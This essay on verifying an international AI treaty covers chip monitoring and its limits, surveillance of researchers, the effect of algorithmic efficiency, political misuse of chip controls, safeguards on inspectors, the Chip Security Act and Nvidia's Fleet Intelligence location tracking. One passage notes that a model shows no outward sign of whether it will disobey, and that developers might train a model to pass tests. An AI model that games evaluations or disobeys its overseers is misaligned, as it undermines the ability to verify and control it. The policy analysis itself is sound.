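According to *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David, in Somerville, 2026), a halt would probably require shutting down data centres until tools for verifying AI workloads are ready. With better verification, companies could turn the data centres back on and keep running existing models, which would make a treaty much less costly.

### What hardware can't reveal

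Inspectors can measure how much training took place more easily than they can establish what a model will do. Under a 1987 treaty, American inspectors used neutron radiation to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026) points out that a model gives no comparable outward sign of whether it will disobey an order.

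*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes chip features that would let an outsider test a model without seeing its parameters, and would hide the questions from the developer so that it couldn't train the model to pass. This would protect both sides' secrets, but it wouldn't help if the test missed the danger. Chips are therefore a better basis for limiting training than for guaranteeing safe behaviour.

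People can reveal things that equipment misses, such as a hidden site or falsified records. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to work well, and both have long been part of arms control. In May 2026, the US Senate passed a bill that would give people who report chip smuggling 10 to 30 percent of the resulting fines, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The bill would also protect informants from dismissal. Large rewards could, however, encourage false accusations against colleagues.

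*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a RAND working paper, combines six largely independent layers of checks, some involving hardware and others personnel, so that one failure doesn't ruin the system. Monitoring chips can therefore reduce the need to question or spy on people, but even specialists in hardware verification don't propose relying on it alone.

### Watching researchers

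MIRI's draft treaty would restrict research as well as training, and chip monitoring can't detect research done on a whiteboard. *How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals and finds that two, both led by Scher, include monitoring where AI researchers work. A researcher who left a leading laboratory and disappeared from public view might be working on a secret project or might have retired.

The number of people involved could be small at first, since the leading companies have only about 5,000 technical staff. But the treaty's ban also covers teaching and publishing. A student who found a more efficient way to train models on a laptop could break the law by posting it online. To enforce the ban, officials would have to read papers and decide which ideas were too dangerous to share. In the United States, they could expect a constitutional challenge on free speech grounds.

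This is a much narrower intrusion than a camera around everyone's neck, but it is still serious for the people affected, most of whom would have done nothing wrong. A treaty that limited only chips would avoid this intrusion, but better algorithms would then weaken the limit sooner.

### Smaller machines, more people

If algorithms keep improving at their recent pace, a job that takes 10,000 H100s today will take 100 in a little over four years, and the hardware would fit in a shipping container instead of needing a site that a satellite can find. *How to Catch a GPU* cites estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. At the smaller size, inspectors would also have to consider ordinary businesses, because millions of them use that much electricity.

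After another four years at the same pace, one H100 would be enough. Monitoring would then extend to small offices and homes, which Scher and his co-authors reject. If restrictions on research halved that pace, the number of chips needed would take more than eight years to fall from 10,000 to 100. Governments may therefore have to monitor several thousand researchers early, monitor far more computer owners later, or accept that the limit will eventually fail. Chips can most plausibly replace people as the target of monitoring over the next few years, but a treaty meant to last decades can't depend on this.

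### Using chip controls for other purposes

A system that decides who may have chips can serve many purposes besides safety. The Trump administration said it would let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China if the US government received 25 percent of the sales revenue, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). A government that earns money from licences has a reason to approve sales it might otherwise block. The Gain AI Act, proposed in 2025, would have given American companies first claim on AI chips without making anyone's models safer.

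Political misuse is also possible, against a company that has displeased the president or a rival country's ordinary data centres. China is already wary. In 2025 it rebuked Nvidia after American lawmakers suggested tracking and remotely disabling chips, according to Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification* (2026). If the United States used one tracking system both to hold China back and to verify a treaty, China would have good reason to refuse that system and would find a jointly run one easier to accept.

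### Limits on the monitors

Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, want governments to speed up work on verification but avoid creating a regulator that is likely to be misused. Several protections could help:

- **A narrow remit.** Inspectors could collect only what they need to check the limit, and the law could forbid them to share it with tax, immigration or trade officials. Equipment can enforce part of this. Lucid Computing is developing software that would report only yes or no to a question such as whether a chip is training a model.
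- **Independent courts.** A judge would have to approve any search of a home or of stored customer messages. Companies and researchers could appeal against a shutdown or a ban. Where judges can't overrule the government, technical limits on what inspectors can see matter more.
- **Published rules.** Governments could publish the list of monitored chips, the size limits, and the number of inspections and violations each year. Outsiders could examine the monitoring software for hidden functions.
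- **Expiry dates.** Powers would end unless legislators renewed them. A country might wait for that date and then start training, so one compromise is to let powers over people expire quickly while inspections of large data centres continue.

Like Bostrom's safeguards, these would work better against ordinary abuse than against a government determined to ignore its own laws. But a narrow system would give such a government less to misuse.

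### Chip-location law and the first large trial

In early December 2026, the United States was close to requiring checks on where exported AI chips go. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 in March, as ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reported. On December 3, the last senator whose approval the act needed agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but it had not yet passed that year's.

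The committee's version of the Chip Security Act gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism for advanced chips sent abroad. The mechanism could be a signal from the chip, a company's own declaration or an inspection. The bill doesn't require tracking technology or an off-switch. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the text allows "periodic" inspections but doesn't require any to be unannounced. Rehman has no legal training, but the point is sound, because an owner who knows when an inspection is coming can prepare for it.

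Chipmakers have given mixed accounts of whether tracking is feasible. Nvidia's industry association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Representative Bill Foster says Nvidia's representatives privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

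On November 30, Nvidia said it would require companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips to use its Fleet Intelligence software. This is the closest thing to a large pilot of chip monitoring in 2026. The software collects data from servers and uses communication delays to help estimate where the chips are, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). The software already covers more than 100,000 chips, or about half a percent of the 20.2 million in Epoch AI's count.

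Nvidia also plans physical inspections but has disclosed no penalties for customers who refuse, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. The monitoring data goes to a cloud service that Nvidia runs, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). Customers therefore have to trust their supplier as well as the American officials who audit them. The system is meant to show whether chips have left their approved locations, but an agreement on superintelligence would also need to establish what the chips were used for.
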